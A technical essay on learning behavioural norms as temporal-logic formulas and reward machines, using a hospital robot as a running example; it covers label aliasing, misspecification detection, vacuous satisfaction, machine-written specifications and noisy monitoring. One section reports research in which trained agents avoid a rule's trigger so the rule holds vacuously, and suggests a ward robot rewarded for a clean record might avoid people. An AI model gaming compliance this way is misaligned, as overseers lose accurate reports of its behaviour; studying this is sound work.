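The ward's learner could not find the rule to be silent near sleeping patients, because speaking beside a sleeping patient and speaking beside an awake one can get the same labels.

### Histories with the same trace

A history is the complete sequence of situations in a recording, including what the robot or the person did in each. The labeling function L turns a history h into its trace L(h). A norm gives each history a verdict V(h), acceptable or unacceptable, and a formula expresses the norm if it is true of exactly the acceptable histories. Such a formula can exist only if every two histories h and h′ meet the condition

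L(h) = L(h′) implies V(h) = V(h′).

In words, any two histories with the same trace must deserve the same verdict.

To prove this, suppose that h is acceptable, h′ is unacceptable, and they have the same trace. The truth of a formula depends only on the trace, so any formula φ is true of both histories or false of both. If φ is true of both, it wrongly accepts h′, and if it is false of both, it wrongly rejects h. So no formula expresses the norm.

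More data cannot help, because the argument does not depend on the number of recordings. A better detector cannot help either, because L is already the true labeling function, and a perfect detector would only reproduce it. Reward machines have the same limit, since two histories with the same trace take a machine through the same states and earn the same rewards.

Two situations are aliased if they get the same labels although the norm requires different conduct in them. A formula can still separate them if their earlier labels differ. Suppose one nurse stands at a closed door because an alarm has sounded and another stands there on a routine round. If the vocabulary has a proposition for the alarm, their traces differ at the step when it sounded, and a formula can refer to that step. Formulas fail to separate the situations only when their whole traces match.

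Meeting the condition is nearly enough for a norm to have a formula. If recordings have a maximum length, one can describe every acceptable trace step by step and join the descriptions with "or", though the resulting formula is usually very long. Without a limit on length, some norms meet the condition but have no formula in linear temporal logic. One example is "a person must be near at an even number of steps", which a two-state reward machine can track. Real norms seldom involve this kind of counting, so in practice the question is whether the labels contain the relevant facts.

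### An assumption in work on reward machines

Papers on reward machines usually state this condition as an assumption without examining it further. Parac and colleagues write that the labeling function "must preserve sufficient information from histories" to determine the reward and the end of an episode. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes a search for a "perfect" machine, "assuming one exists" for the given labeling function. The state of such a machine, together with the agent's current observation, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would.

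The same paper proves that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can hold only finitely many different beliefs about the hidden state of its environment. The proof uses a vocabulary with one proposition for every combination of an action and an observation, so the labels discard nothing that the agent perceives. Designers who have settled on five propositions cannot rely on the theorem. The vocabulary would also limit their search, because the search merges the training traces into a tree in which identical beginnings share a branch, and assigns one machine state to each point of the tree.

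Wrong labels can break the condition too. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe a robot that must carry coffee to an office through a ten-cell workspace. Its faulty sensors label two neighboring cells as the office, although only one is. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no reward machine over these labels can reproduce the reward. For example, if the robot may stand still for a step, a route that ends in the real office has the same trace as one that stops in the neighboring cell and waits there. A better sensor would solve the problem in this case.

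### The ward door

Suppose a hospital wants a program to learn how to enter patients' rooms and gives it two propositions. The proposition at_door is true when somebody is about to pass a closed ward door, and waits is true when that person knocks and waits for an answer. In 100 recorded encounters, nurses knock and wait 90 times. In the other 10, a patient has collapsed and the nurse enters at once. Every label is correct, and every nurse acts properly.

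A nurse who bursts in on a collapsed patient and one who bursts in on a patient getting dressed leave the same trace, with at_door true and waits false. The norm approves of the first and condemns the second, so the condition fails. With these propositions, a rule for the door can require waiting, forbid waiting, or leave the choice open. Forbidding it contradicts 90 encounters, and leaving the choice open gives no guidance. The best available rule is "always wait", or

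G(at_door → waits),

and the 10 emergencies look like 10% noise. A noise-tolerant learner would return this rule and stop.

More recordings would only strengthen the learner's mistaken conclusion that nurses break the rule one time in ten. The standard error of the 10% estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 encounters and 0.3 with 10,000. A robot that obeyed the rule would still knock and wait outside a room where somebody had collapsed.

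A rule with a probability, such as "wait with a chance of 90%", matches the recorded frequencies exactly but produces worse conduct than "always wait". In 100 similar encounters, a robot following it would on average barge in on 9 of the 90 ordinary visits and wait outside during 9 of the 10 emergencies, for a total of 18 wrong decisions, compared with 10 under "always wait".

### A stand-in for the missing proposition

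The vocabulary could also include a third proposition, night. Nurses make few routine visits at night, and during the day somebody is usually already in the room when a patient collapses. So 12 of the 100 encounters happen at night, and 9 of those are emergencies. The other 88 happen during the day, and 1 is an emergency.

The learner can now consider the rule "wait, except at night". Like the method of Kasenberg and Scheutz, it compares how often the staff broke a rule with how often random behavior would break it. For simplicity, this example counts each encounter once, without discounting, and assumes that a nurse acting at random is equally likely to wait or enter.

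| Rule | Symbols | Broken by staff | Broken by coin toss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(at_door → waits) | 4 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| G((at_door ∧ ¬night) → waits) | 7 | 1 | 44 | −43 |
| G((at_door ∧ ¬emergency) → waits), not available | 7 | 0 | 45 | −45 |

A lower score is better, so the rule with the night exception beats "always wait". In general, exempting a proposition improves this score exactly when the proposition holds in more encounters that look like violations than encounters that look compliant. Here it holds in 9 of the former and 3 of the latter. The score does not depend on whether nurses have any reason to care about the proposition.

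A robot that enters at once whenever the rule allows would have made 4 wrong decisions in the recorded encounters: 3 unannounced entries on routine visits at night and 1 wait during a daytime emergency. A robot that always waits would have made 10. Then the hospital gives the robot the late medicine round, and 60 of the next 100 encounters happen at night, 51 of them routine. The day again has 1 emergency. The robot now makes 52 wrong decisions, because it enters unannounced on the 51 routine night visits and waits during the daytime emergency, while always waiting would still have led to 10.

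The formula gives the staff a chance to catch this error before it does harm. A nurse who reads "wait, except at night" will probably object that patients need more quiet at night, and she can say what she had been responding to. The staff would be more likely to miss a stand-in that sounds sensible. If the learner had used "a second nurse is running", most readers would approve the rule, but it would fail when a nurse runs to catch an elevator.

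### Telling noise from a missing proposition

Apparent violations that come from random slips should be spread evenly over the recordings. If 10 slips fell at random among the 100 encounters, the chance that at least 9 would land in the 12 at night is about one in 900 million. The hospital can check for such a cluster only if it has kept more than the labels, such as timestamps or video. A cluster shows only that the violations have a common cause, which could be a detector's blind spot, like the camera that never recognizes people in wheelchairs.

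Comparing people also helps. If all 10 violations came from one nurse, carelessness would be a good explanation. The hospital could show the same 100 recorded situations to two nurses and ask each what to do. If each would forget to knock 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would choose to enter at once in about 1 situation. If both respond to emergencies, both would choose to enter at once in about 10. Agreement can still reflect a shared bad habit, such as not knocking when the ward is short of staff.

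The most informative check is to ask the person why they broke the learned rule. "Sorry, I forgot" suggests noise, while "he had stopped breathing" justifies the act and identifies the proposition missing from the vocabulary. People can invent reasons afterwards, so a justification is stronger evidence if colleagues who have not heard it give the same one.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, prove a result that amounts to a stricter test. If somebody behaves differently in the same situation after two different histories, the traces of those histories must lead the reward machine to different states. This is impossible if the traces are identical, so one such pair of histories shows that the labels are insufficient, however large the machine. Behaving differently here means having different action probabilities, which take many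 repetitions to estimate, because a single odd action could be a slip. Shehab and colleagues use the result to learn the labels along with the machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues had listed as an unsolved problem in 2020.

### Measuring whether any hypothesis fits

Robot learners that use reward functions face the same problem, with numerical features in place of propositions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observed that most methods ask which of the robot's hypotheses is right and never whether any of them is. Their robot assumes that a person moves its arm along a path x with probability

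P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · θᵀΦ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists the features of the path, θ is a list of weights that says how much the person minds each feature, and β says how closely the person's behavior follows those weights. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and a very large β means nearly perfect behavior. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates β together with θ, and if β comes out low for every θ, it concludes that it does not understand what the person is doing.

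A robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table illustrates the method. The arm represents three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop.

| Demonstration | What the robot infers |
|---|---|
| Simulated, perfect, cup kept close to the table | The right weights, with the highest β |
| By a real person, cup kept close to the table | The right weights, with a lower β |
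| Simulated, perfect, cup kept away from the person's body | No clear weights, with the lowest β |

The robot's features do not include the cup's distance from the person's body, so it cannot explain even a flawless demonstration of keeping the right distance. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring the input would be a poor choice here, since a nurse who pushes the robot away from a patient for a reason it cannot represent is probably enforcing a norm. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learned far fewer wrong lessons from corrections unrelated to its features and still learned well from relevant ones.

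The ward door shows where the method has trouble. Let the penalty for entering without waiting be 1 and the penalty for waiting be 0, so that the model puts the odds of waiting at e^β to 1. If the observed odds are 90 to 10, then β = ln 9, or about 2.2. That value describes a nurse who follows the rule a little carelessly, so nothing would alert the designers to a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise, especially when the robot has many hypotheses to choose from, and that only much more input from people reveals it.

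More data with the same mix would leave β at 2.2, but splitting the data into day and night gives two very different values. By day, the odds are 87 to 1 and β is about 4.5. At night, the nurses wait only 3 times in 12, and the best β for the same preference is 0. The problem therefore shows up in the confidence estimate if somebody computes it separately for different hours, places and people, including categories that have no proposition.

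Demonstrations can also be ambiguous about features the robot already knows. Somebody who carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated people who did or did not attend to it. It then names the feature that the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, these demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behavior by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for new demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

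The gain is small. Merker and colleagues also told participants all four goals of the task beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature. The result therefore supports using the explanations but does not test the detection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when the robot asks which of several behaviors they prefer.

Both methods start from a fixed list of features. On the ward, Merker and colleagues' robot could detect that waiting varies and ask about it, but it would learn only from the new demonstrations, in which emergencies would again have no label. If the nurse said "except when somebody has collapsed", the robot could not learn from the remark.

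FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses typed corrections to find missing features. When a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model judges whether the robot's current features capture it. If not, the model proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it. FLEX thus needs only one sentence to find a gap that Bobu and colleagues' method might miss after a hundred demonstrations.

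However, FLEX depends on somebody noticing the misconduct and complaining, while the confidence estimate works on recordings in which nobody complains. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which its developers say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Some hospital customs may be like this. Finally, FLEX learns weighted sums of features, not rules that unfold over time, so it has not yet shown that the approach works for temporal-logic norms.

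### The cost of a larger vocabulary

Adding a proposition for emergencies would solve the ward door problem, and anyone who has worked on a ward could have suggested it to the designers. A language model could list hundreds of other relevant facts in a minute, but the case for adding more propositions is weaker as a general policy because each one has drawbacks.

A vocabulary of n propositions gives 2ⁿ possible label sets. The number of formulas also grows, and Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that it grows exponentially with formula length. The table counts the formulas with exactly seven symbols, the length of the formula for "wait, except in an emergency", using the operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨, → and U.

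| Propositions | Possible label sets | Formulas with seven symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 119 million |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 3.0 billion |

With five propositions, each further symbol multiplies the number of formulas by about ten. Many of these formulas are equivalent, and good tools avoid checking them one by one, so the actual work is less than these counts suggest. Even so, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, note that programs which learn temporal-logic formulas from good examples alone are often slow because there are so many candidates, or else are limited to a few templates. For reward machines, *FORM* (2025) reports that learning "quickly becomes unfeasible" as the number of machine states or propositions increases.

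A larger vocabulary also contains more stand-ins, a second drawback that a faster computer would not remove. Suppose the designers add 50 irrelevant propositions, such as "a phone is ringing" or "a cart stands in the corridor", and each holds in a random 1% of the door encounters. Each has a 4% chance of holding in more emergencies than routine visits, in which case adding it as an exception improves the score of "always wait". The chance that this happens for at least one of the 50 is 87%. The typical improvement is only half a point, so a learner with a strong preference for short formulas would ignore it, but that learner would also ignore a genuine exception that occurred only once in the recordings.

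Each proposition also needs a definition and a detector, which somebody has to build, test and maintain. If 50 detectors each raise a false alarm in 1% of the steps where their proposition does not hold, and their errors are independent, about 40% of steps contain at least one false alarm. Some propositions are hard to detect. A robot in the corridor may be unable to detect that a patient behind a closed door has collapsed unless it receives the signal from the patient's monitor.

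No finite list of propositions is sure to be complete. A vocabulary that records everything the robot perceives, like the one in the existence proof for perfect reward machines, would lose no information. But for a robot with a camera, it would need a proposition for every possible image, and nobody could read the resulting rules.

The alternative is to start with a modest vocabulary and add a proposition when there is evidence of a gap. Experiments with FLEX suggest that adding is not enough. In a simulated kitchen and a simulated landscape with lava, a comparison method that could only add features matched FLEX's perfect score of 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature and had no superfluous ones. When the task also required dropping an irrelevant feature, that method scored 0.59, while FLEX, which can also remove features, still scored 1.00. Over sequences of five corrections to a robot arm,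 the comparison methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Removing features can also make a learned norm lose its rare exceptions. After each correction, FLEX's language model selects the features that are still relevant, given what the person has just said. If a nurse corrects how the robot delivers linen, the model may drop "emergency" as irrelevant, and the error would show only at the next emergency. FLEX kept its performance on earlier tasks throughout the five-step sequences, but those tasks all concerned one object and what to keep it away from, whereas a ward's rare exceptions may go unmentioned for months.

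## Rules that hold because their trigger never occurs

The rule "every request is followed by an acknowledgment", or G(request → F acknowledgment), is true of a system that answers every request. It is also true of a system that never receives a request because its request button is unplugged, since an if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. A rule is vacuously satisfied when it holds only because its trigger never occurred, or because the formula allows every behavior. Vacuous satisfaction is no evidence of how the system would behave if the trigger did occur.

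The same problem occurs in model checking, where a program checks whether a formula holds for every possible behavior of a design, often a computer chip. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) quote IBM researchers who found in 1997 that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first checks of a new chip design. According to the IBM team, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the environment.

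### The replacement test

To test whether part of a formula matters, engineers replace it with true, then with false, and check the formula each time. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking chip security, states the theorem behind this test: the part has no effect on the formula in a given system exactly when checking both versions gives the same result. If the formula is true and the part occurs only once, it is enough to check the replacement that makes the formula harder to satisfy.

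For R1, G(near_person → slow), the harder versions are:

| Part replaced | Replaced by | New formula | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | false | G ¬near_person | nobody was ever near |
| near_person | true | G slow | the robot was always slow |

If G ¬near_person is true of a recording, R1 holds there whatever the value of slow. If G slow is true, R1 holds whatever the value of near_person, so the recording cannot distinguish R1 from a rule to be slow everywhere. Both formulas are false of the five-step trace with the nurse and the patient, so whether R1 holds there depends on both near_person and slow.

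The test fails for R2, G(¬interrupting), because *interrupting* combines the trigger and the robot's speech in one proposition. Replacing it by true gives a formula that no trace satisfies, so the test never detects vacuity, even for a robot that spends the month alone in a basement. The equivalent neutral wording, G(in_conversation → ¬robot_speaks), separates the two. Replacing ¬robot_speaks by false gives G ¬in_conversation, which is true in the basement, so the test detects the vacuity.

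Irrelevance needs a more careful definition when a part of a formula occurs more than once. Under the original definition, syntactic vacuity, a part is irrelevant if no replacement formula changes the verdict. For example, G(p → X p) means "once p holds, it keeps holding". Suppose p is "the lamp is on", for a machine whose lamp is always on. If p is the only proposition, every possible replacement has a constant truth value over time, so the formula still holds and p counts as irrelevant. If the vocabulary also includes a proposition for a blinking clock, replacing p with "the clock is lit" makes the formula false, so p counts as relevant even though nothing about the lamp has changed.

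Armoni and colleagues proposed trace vacuity in 2003 to prevent this. It allows p to be replaced by any pattern of true and false over time, whether or not the vocabulary can express that pattern. Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity is sensitive to irrelevant changes in branching-time logics, whose formulas can also refer to alternative futures. Their definition, bisimulation vacuity, gives the same answer for all models with equivalent behavior. It agrees with trace vacuity for linear temporal logic, and with syntactic vacuity when the part being tested occurs only once, so the simple test is enough for R1.

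### Formulas that are empty by themselves

All of these definitions compare a formula with a system. *A framework for inherent vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2009) covers the case where there is a formula but no system. A formula is inherently vacuous if it can be simplified without changing its meaning (*Inherent vacuity in lattice automata*).

Even trained people write such formulas. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate requirements from English. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed would go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote, in effect,

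F(fast → G fast),

with limits of 30 seconds on the F and 20 seconds on the G. This is true of every drive. If the vehicle is ever at or below 100 in the first 30 seconds, the if-then part is true at that moment. If it is above 100 throughout, it stays above 100 for 20 seconds from the start. The participant should have written "and" instead of "if … then".

A formula can also be empty because of how the designers defined its propositions. No trace can violate G(interrupting → robot_speaks), because the ward's designers defined interrupting so that the robot must be speaking. A program that treats the two propositions as unrelated cannot detect this. Dokhanchi and colleagues make the same point about "speed above 100" and "speed above 80", and their tool replaces such overlapping conditions with non-overlapping ones before it checks a formula.

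### Machine-written specifications

Language models now write many formal specifications, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 counted how many were vacuous. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) examined 905 formulas that two tools wrote for two chip designs. They found that 244 (27%) were vacuous, ranging from 22% to 33% across the four combinations of tool and design. The main cause was mismatched names. The trigger referred to a signal that did not exist in the chip, so it could never occur. The usual coverage scores, which measure how much of the design the formulas exercise, stayed high regardless.

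Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, had three language models turn written access policies into clauses that deny requests. They then checked exhaustively for clauses that denied something the policy allowed. Twelve of the 113 clauses passed because they applied to no request. One policy sentence, for example, restricted "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. In another test, they deliberately wrote clauses with the everyday names from the policy text instead of the system's own names. All six of these clauses were vacuous, and all six passed.

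*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline in which a language model writes small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement about what the result should be, so it had proved little more than that these programs were well formed and would finish. The 94.7% is the highest such figure and needs the most caution, because the example in the pipeline's prompt had no such statement either and the model was probably imitating it. Only 1.9% of the programs referred to a separately written specification, but Vempaty and colleagues warn that a formula without such a reference can still be meaningful.

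Vacuity may not be the main fault in machine-written specifications. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models writing specifications for faulty programs more often copied the fault into the specification than wrote one that was merely too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 against 12 in one setting and 21 against 13 in another.

Tools have begun to check for vacuity. Ankireddy and colleagues compared their tool with eleven earlier ones, none of which checked for it. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a program tests whether each formula's trigger can occur. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies the replacement idea to mathematics by swapping a theorem's conclusion for a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. The developers added this check after a comparison of wording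 had rated one theorem as faithful although its assumptions could never all be true.

None of these studies concerns norms learned from behavior, so their percentages do not apply to the ward. Very similar naming errors can occur there, however, because a designer can easily give a learner a proposition that no sensor ever reports.

### Why a norm rule can hold vacuously

Suppose the robot's log shows that R1 held all month and that near_person never occurred. Four different causes would explain this.

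| Cause | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger does not arise | The robot works at night in an empty basement | A count of people on its route that does not use the robot's sensors |
| The detector never reports it | Tape covers the camera | A person who steps in front of the robot on purpose |
| The robot avoids it | The robot takes detours around occupied corridors | A comparison with the routes the staff chose for the same deliveries |
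| The formula rules nothing out | The learner returned G(slow → slow) instead of R1 | A solver's failure to find any trace that breaks the rule |

Comparing counts with a second camera shows whether the basement is empty or the first camera's lens is covered, since the first camera misses triggers only in the second case. Avoidance is harder to recognize, because the sensors work and the trigger really is rare.

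Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured avoidance in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. An extra clause required the agent to visit a "reset" square later if it stepped on an "activation" square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal safely, one visiting both squares and the other visiting neither. Both routes satisfy the rule, but only the first triggers the extra clause.

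Bacchiani scores a trained agent by

V = 1 − P(the clause mattered | the agent satisfied the rule),

where the clause mattered on a run if the run would have broken the rule had the reset been impossible. V is 1 for an agent that always avoids the activation square and 0 for one that always visits both. To allow for worlds that force a high score, Bacchiani also computes the lowest V that any sufficiently compliant agent could reach. On the lake this floor is 0, so any avoidance was the agent's own choice.

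All the training methods produced the same task performance, but they affected avoidance differently. When the reward depended only on satisfying the whole rule at the end, 44 of 50 agents scored higher on V than comparable agents, by 0.24 on average. When agents were also rewarded for progress toward satisfying the rule, they scored 0.17 lower than comparable agents. On the ward, rewarding the robot for a clean R1 record might likewise teach it to stay away from people.

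In another of Bacchiani's worlds, every trained taxi avoided the situation that would have triggered a maintenance visit. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment, but the taxis could also share a preference, for example for the shortest route. Only the floor would show whether a different choice was possible.

A robot that avoids people may be more considerate than one that drives slowly past them. Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A framework for ranking vacuity results*, note that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless, and propose ranking them by a probability. The hospital's practical concern is that a closed fire door may one day force the robot into a crowded corridor, where nobody has observed it. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger to occur.

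Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause and retraining can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced what the agent learned. An agent that always satisfies the stricter rule also always satisfies the looser one, so it is optimal for both, and any difference between the two training runs may be chance.

### Why learners return empty formulas

A learner that receives only recordings of good conduct and looks for the shortest formula true of all of them can return "true" or G true. If the designers exclude the constants, it can still return G(slow → slow). More recordings of good conduct can never rule these formulas out.

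Some formulas can be violated in principle but hold on the recordings only because their trigger never occurs there. If the staff never interrupted anyone, then G(interrupting → slow) and G(interrupting → ¬slow) both fit every recording, even though they require opposite conduct when staff do interrupt, a situation the learner has never seen.

The violation-cost learner excludes G true by comparing with random behavior, but this comparison is weaker when random behavior seldom triggers the rule. If a randomly driven robot is near a person in one step out of 200 and is moving fast in half of those steps, it breaks R1 about once in 400 steps. A correct R1 then scores only slightly better than an empty formula.

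Another remedy is to require a minimum number of triggering cases. Process mining, which extracts rules from records such as an office's event logs, has standard measures for this. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019) defines a rule's support as the share of triggers that the required event followed, and its confidence as the support multiplied by the share of traces in which the trigger occurred. Suppose an evacuation alarm sounded in 2 of 100 recordings and staff cleared the corridor both times. The evacuation rule would have a support of 1 and a confidence of 0.02. A confidence threshold of 0.1 would remove rules that were never triggered, but it would also remove this one. Norms for emergencies tend to have rare triggers, so designers should review the rejected rules instead of deleting them.

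The learner can also choose the most restrictive formula that fits, a method Gaglione and colleagues describe for recordings of good conduct alone. The learner considers formulas up to a fixed size and returns one that accepts every recording, provided no other formula within that size accepts them all and allows strictly fewer traces. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) finds such a rule, in the form of an automaton, by repeatedly running a solver to find a stricter one that still fits, until none exists. From recordings of a drone, the method learned in 36 seconds that the drone either glides all the time or never glides. The formula, (F glides) → (G glides), is vacuously true of flights without gliding, but it still excludes flights in which the drone glides only part of the time.

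This method replaces G(interrupting → slow) with the stricter and shorter G(¬interrupting), which is the right rule on the ward. But it also forbids everything that never happened in the recordings, as far as the size limit allows. If the staff never used the robot's voice, the learner would include G(¬robot_speaks) in its rule, and the robot could not warn anyone about a loose drip.

Examples of bad conduct are the most direct remedy, because an empty formula accepts them too. Collecting them can be expensive or dangerous, as with the crashed cars and injured pedestrians that Gaglione and colleagues mention. Chip designers avoid the problem by making bad examples artificially. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, inserted 20 faults per round into each circuit and had a language model strengthen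 its formulas if they caught fewer than 85% of the usable faults. For six of seven circuits, the formulas eventually caught at least 90%. For the seventh, a memory controller, they caught 37%, mainly because some timing faults had no visible effect within the period the check covered.

The ward's designers could edit good recordings in the same way, for example by raising the robot's speed at a random step. But this edit creates a violation only if a person was near at that step, so a nurse would have to judge the edited recordings without relying on the robot's labels.

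### SlimChance

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their early learner on a tiny world called SlimChance, which has one good state and one bad state. The agent can try, which leads to the good state with a probability of 1%, or not try, which always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator followed the rule G good, "always be in the good state", as well as it could, so it tried at every step. Two of the three ten-step demonstrations never reached the good state.

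| Score used | Formula | Score | Runs that returned it, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | G false | −0.314 | 18 |
| State-based | G good | −0.314 | 2 |
| Action-based | G good | −0.462 | 20 |

Every behavior satisfies G true and none satisfies G false, so neither gives any guidance. G false would be easier to notice in a compliance log, because it would show a violation at every step.

An agent that tries at every step reaches the good state 1% of the time, and one that acts at random reaches it 0.5% of the time. The state-based score can't reliably detect such a small difference in three short recordings. The twofold difference in expected time in the good state was enough for the action-based score, and the learner found the right rule in every run. Five of those runs also returned G(good ∨ X good), which is longer and scored better, so the designers would still have had to choose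 between the rules.

The tie between G false and G good is puzzling. Under the definition of violation cost, the demonstrator and the random policy both break G false at every step, so they should have the same cost and G false should score 0. Kasenberg and Scheutz report the tie without explaining it. It may come from how their program handled formulas that no path can satisfy.

Requiring the rule to be true of at least one demonstration would have excluded G false, but also G good, which is false of all three demonstrations. A learner that accepts only rules that fit the demonstrations well therefore cannot learn a norm about something that usually fails, such as calming a confused patient.

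### A compliance report for R1

Suppose the hospital's monthly report states that the robot satisfied R1 on 99.9% of its 1,000 trips. The robot's labels show somebody near on only three of these trips, and the robot slowed down on two of them.

*Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) uses three verdicts instead of two: violated, satisfied and vacuously satisfied. With these verdicts and a count from the ward's ceiling cameras, the report would look like this.

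| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Trips on which R1 is true | 999 of 1,000 (99.9%) |
| Vacuously satisfied (nobody near, according to the robot) | 997 |
| Satisfied (somebody near, robot slow) | 2 |
| Violated (somebody near, robot fast) | 1 |
| Compliance when triggered | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 9% to 99% |
| Trips with somebody near, according to the ceiling cameras | 240 |

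The true rate of compliance could be almost anything. If the robot never slowed down for anyone and R1 was triggered on three of 3,000 trips, R1 would still be true on the other 2,997, and the reported rate would be 99.9%. Counting time steps instead of trips would raise the percentage further, because most steps of a triggered trip happen before or after the encounter.

*Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) avoids this inflation by defining the measure as the share of triggers that were fulfilled, or 0 if there were no triggers. A month without encounters would then show 0% instead of 100%. A dash would be even clearer, since 0% could suggest that the robot broke the rule every time.

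The robot reported somebody near on three trips, but the ceiling cameras counted 240 such trips, so the robot missed somebody on at least 237 of them. Its camera needs repair before anyone discusses the compliance rate. If the ceiling cameras had also counted three, either the ward would have been quiet or the robot would have avoided people, and the staff could compare its routes with their own to find out which.

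R2 needs a similar figure, the number of conversations the robot passed, because its formula has no trigger to count.

To learn how the robot behaves near people, the hospital can stage encounters. If the robot slows down in all of 59 independent encounters, the hospital can be 95% confident that it does so at least 95% of the time. To be equally confident of a 99.9% rate, the hospital would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. These figures apply only to the kind of encounter staged, so a test with colleagues standing in full view in a bright corridor would not cover patients in wheelchairs or behind curtains.

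## Situations that appear after the vocabulary is fixed

Suppose the robot has passed all the encounters the hospital staged. The detectors recognize people who stand, sit, use wheelchairs or lie in bed, the staff accept the definitions, and R1 and R2 have worked for a year. Then a patient falls and lies on the floor. A blind visitor brings a guide dog, which waits in the corridor during its owner's appointment. A family rents a visitor robot, a screen on wheels that a patient's daughter steers from her home to talk with her father. None of these situations appear in the recordings, and the designers didn't think of them when they chose the five propositions.

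### What a detector does with an unfamiliar thing

When a robot encounters something outside its vocabulary, a detector can report nothing, so the rules that depend on that detection don't apply. The detector can also put the new thing in the nearest category it has, so the robot applies a rule made for something else. Or its output can change from one step to the next.

Changing answers do particular damage to rules with "until" and "next". Take the rule that the robot stays silent until the conversation is over, (¬robot_speaks) U (¬in_conversation). If the in_conversation label drops out for a single step, the second half of the formula has come true, and the robot may speak for the rest of the conversation. Or suppose that the staff greet everybody who comes near, and the learner has found

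G((¬near_person ∧ X near_person) → X robot_speaks).

If near_person switches on five times while one patient stays in place, the labels contain five arrivals, and the robot greets him five times.

The table below shows the result of applying each behavior to each newcomer. The assumed correct responses are to stop and call the staff for the fallen patient, pass the dog slowly and quietly, and stay silent while the daughter talks with her father. R2 appears in its neutral wording, G(in_conversation → ¬robot_speaks).

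| | Detector reports nothing | Detector picks the nearest category | Answer keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on the floor | Robot passes at full speed, R1 holds: vacuous | Counts as a person, robot slows down and drives on: wrong | Robot slows down, speeds up and greets the patient repeatedly: wrong |
| Guide dog | Robot passes at full speed, R1 holds: vacuous | Counts as a person, robot slows down: right by luck | Robot keeps greeting the dog: wrong |
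| Daughter on the visitor robot | Father seems to talk to himself, robot announces the linen, R2 holds: vacuous | Face on the screen counts as a person, robot stays silent: right by luck | One gap ends the until-rule, robot talks over the daughter: wrong |

The log shows no violations in the three vacuous cases, even though the robot behaves badly. It shows none in the lucky cases either, but a small change would make the robot behave badly in those too. For example, if the daughter switched off her camera and kept talking, her face would disappear and the robot would announce the linen.

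Designers can smooth the labels, for example by ignoring any change that lasts less than a second. This would prevent most of the greetings, but it would also delay the robot's reaction to real changes and would not correct a label that stays wrong.

A better formula does not cure the problem either. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four ways in which a trace can change between a system and its monitor. A rule is immune to a disturbance if its verdict never changes as a result. Applied to three of the ward's rules, the definitions give these results:

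| Disturbance | R1 | (¬robot_speaks) U (¬in_conversation) | G(near_person → X slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutter: a step appears twice | Immune | Immune | Not immune |
| Reordering: two neighboring steps change places | Immune | Not immune | Not immune |
| Loss: a step disappears | Not immune | Not immune | Not immune |
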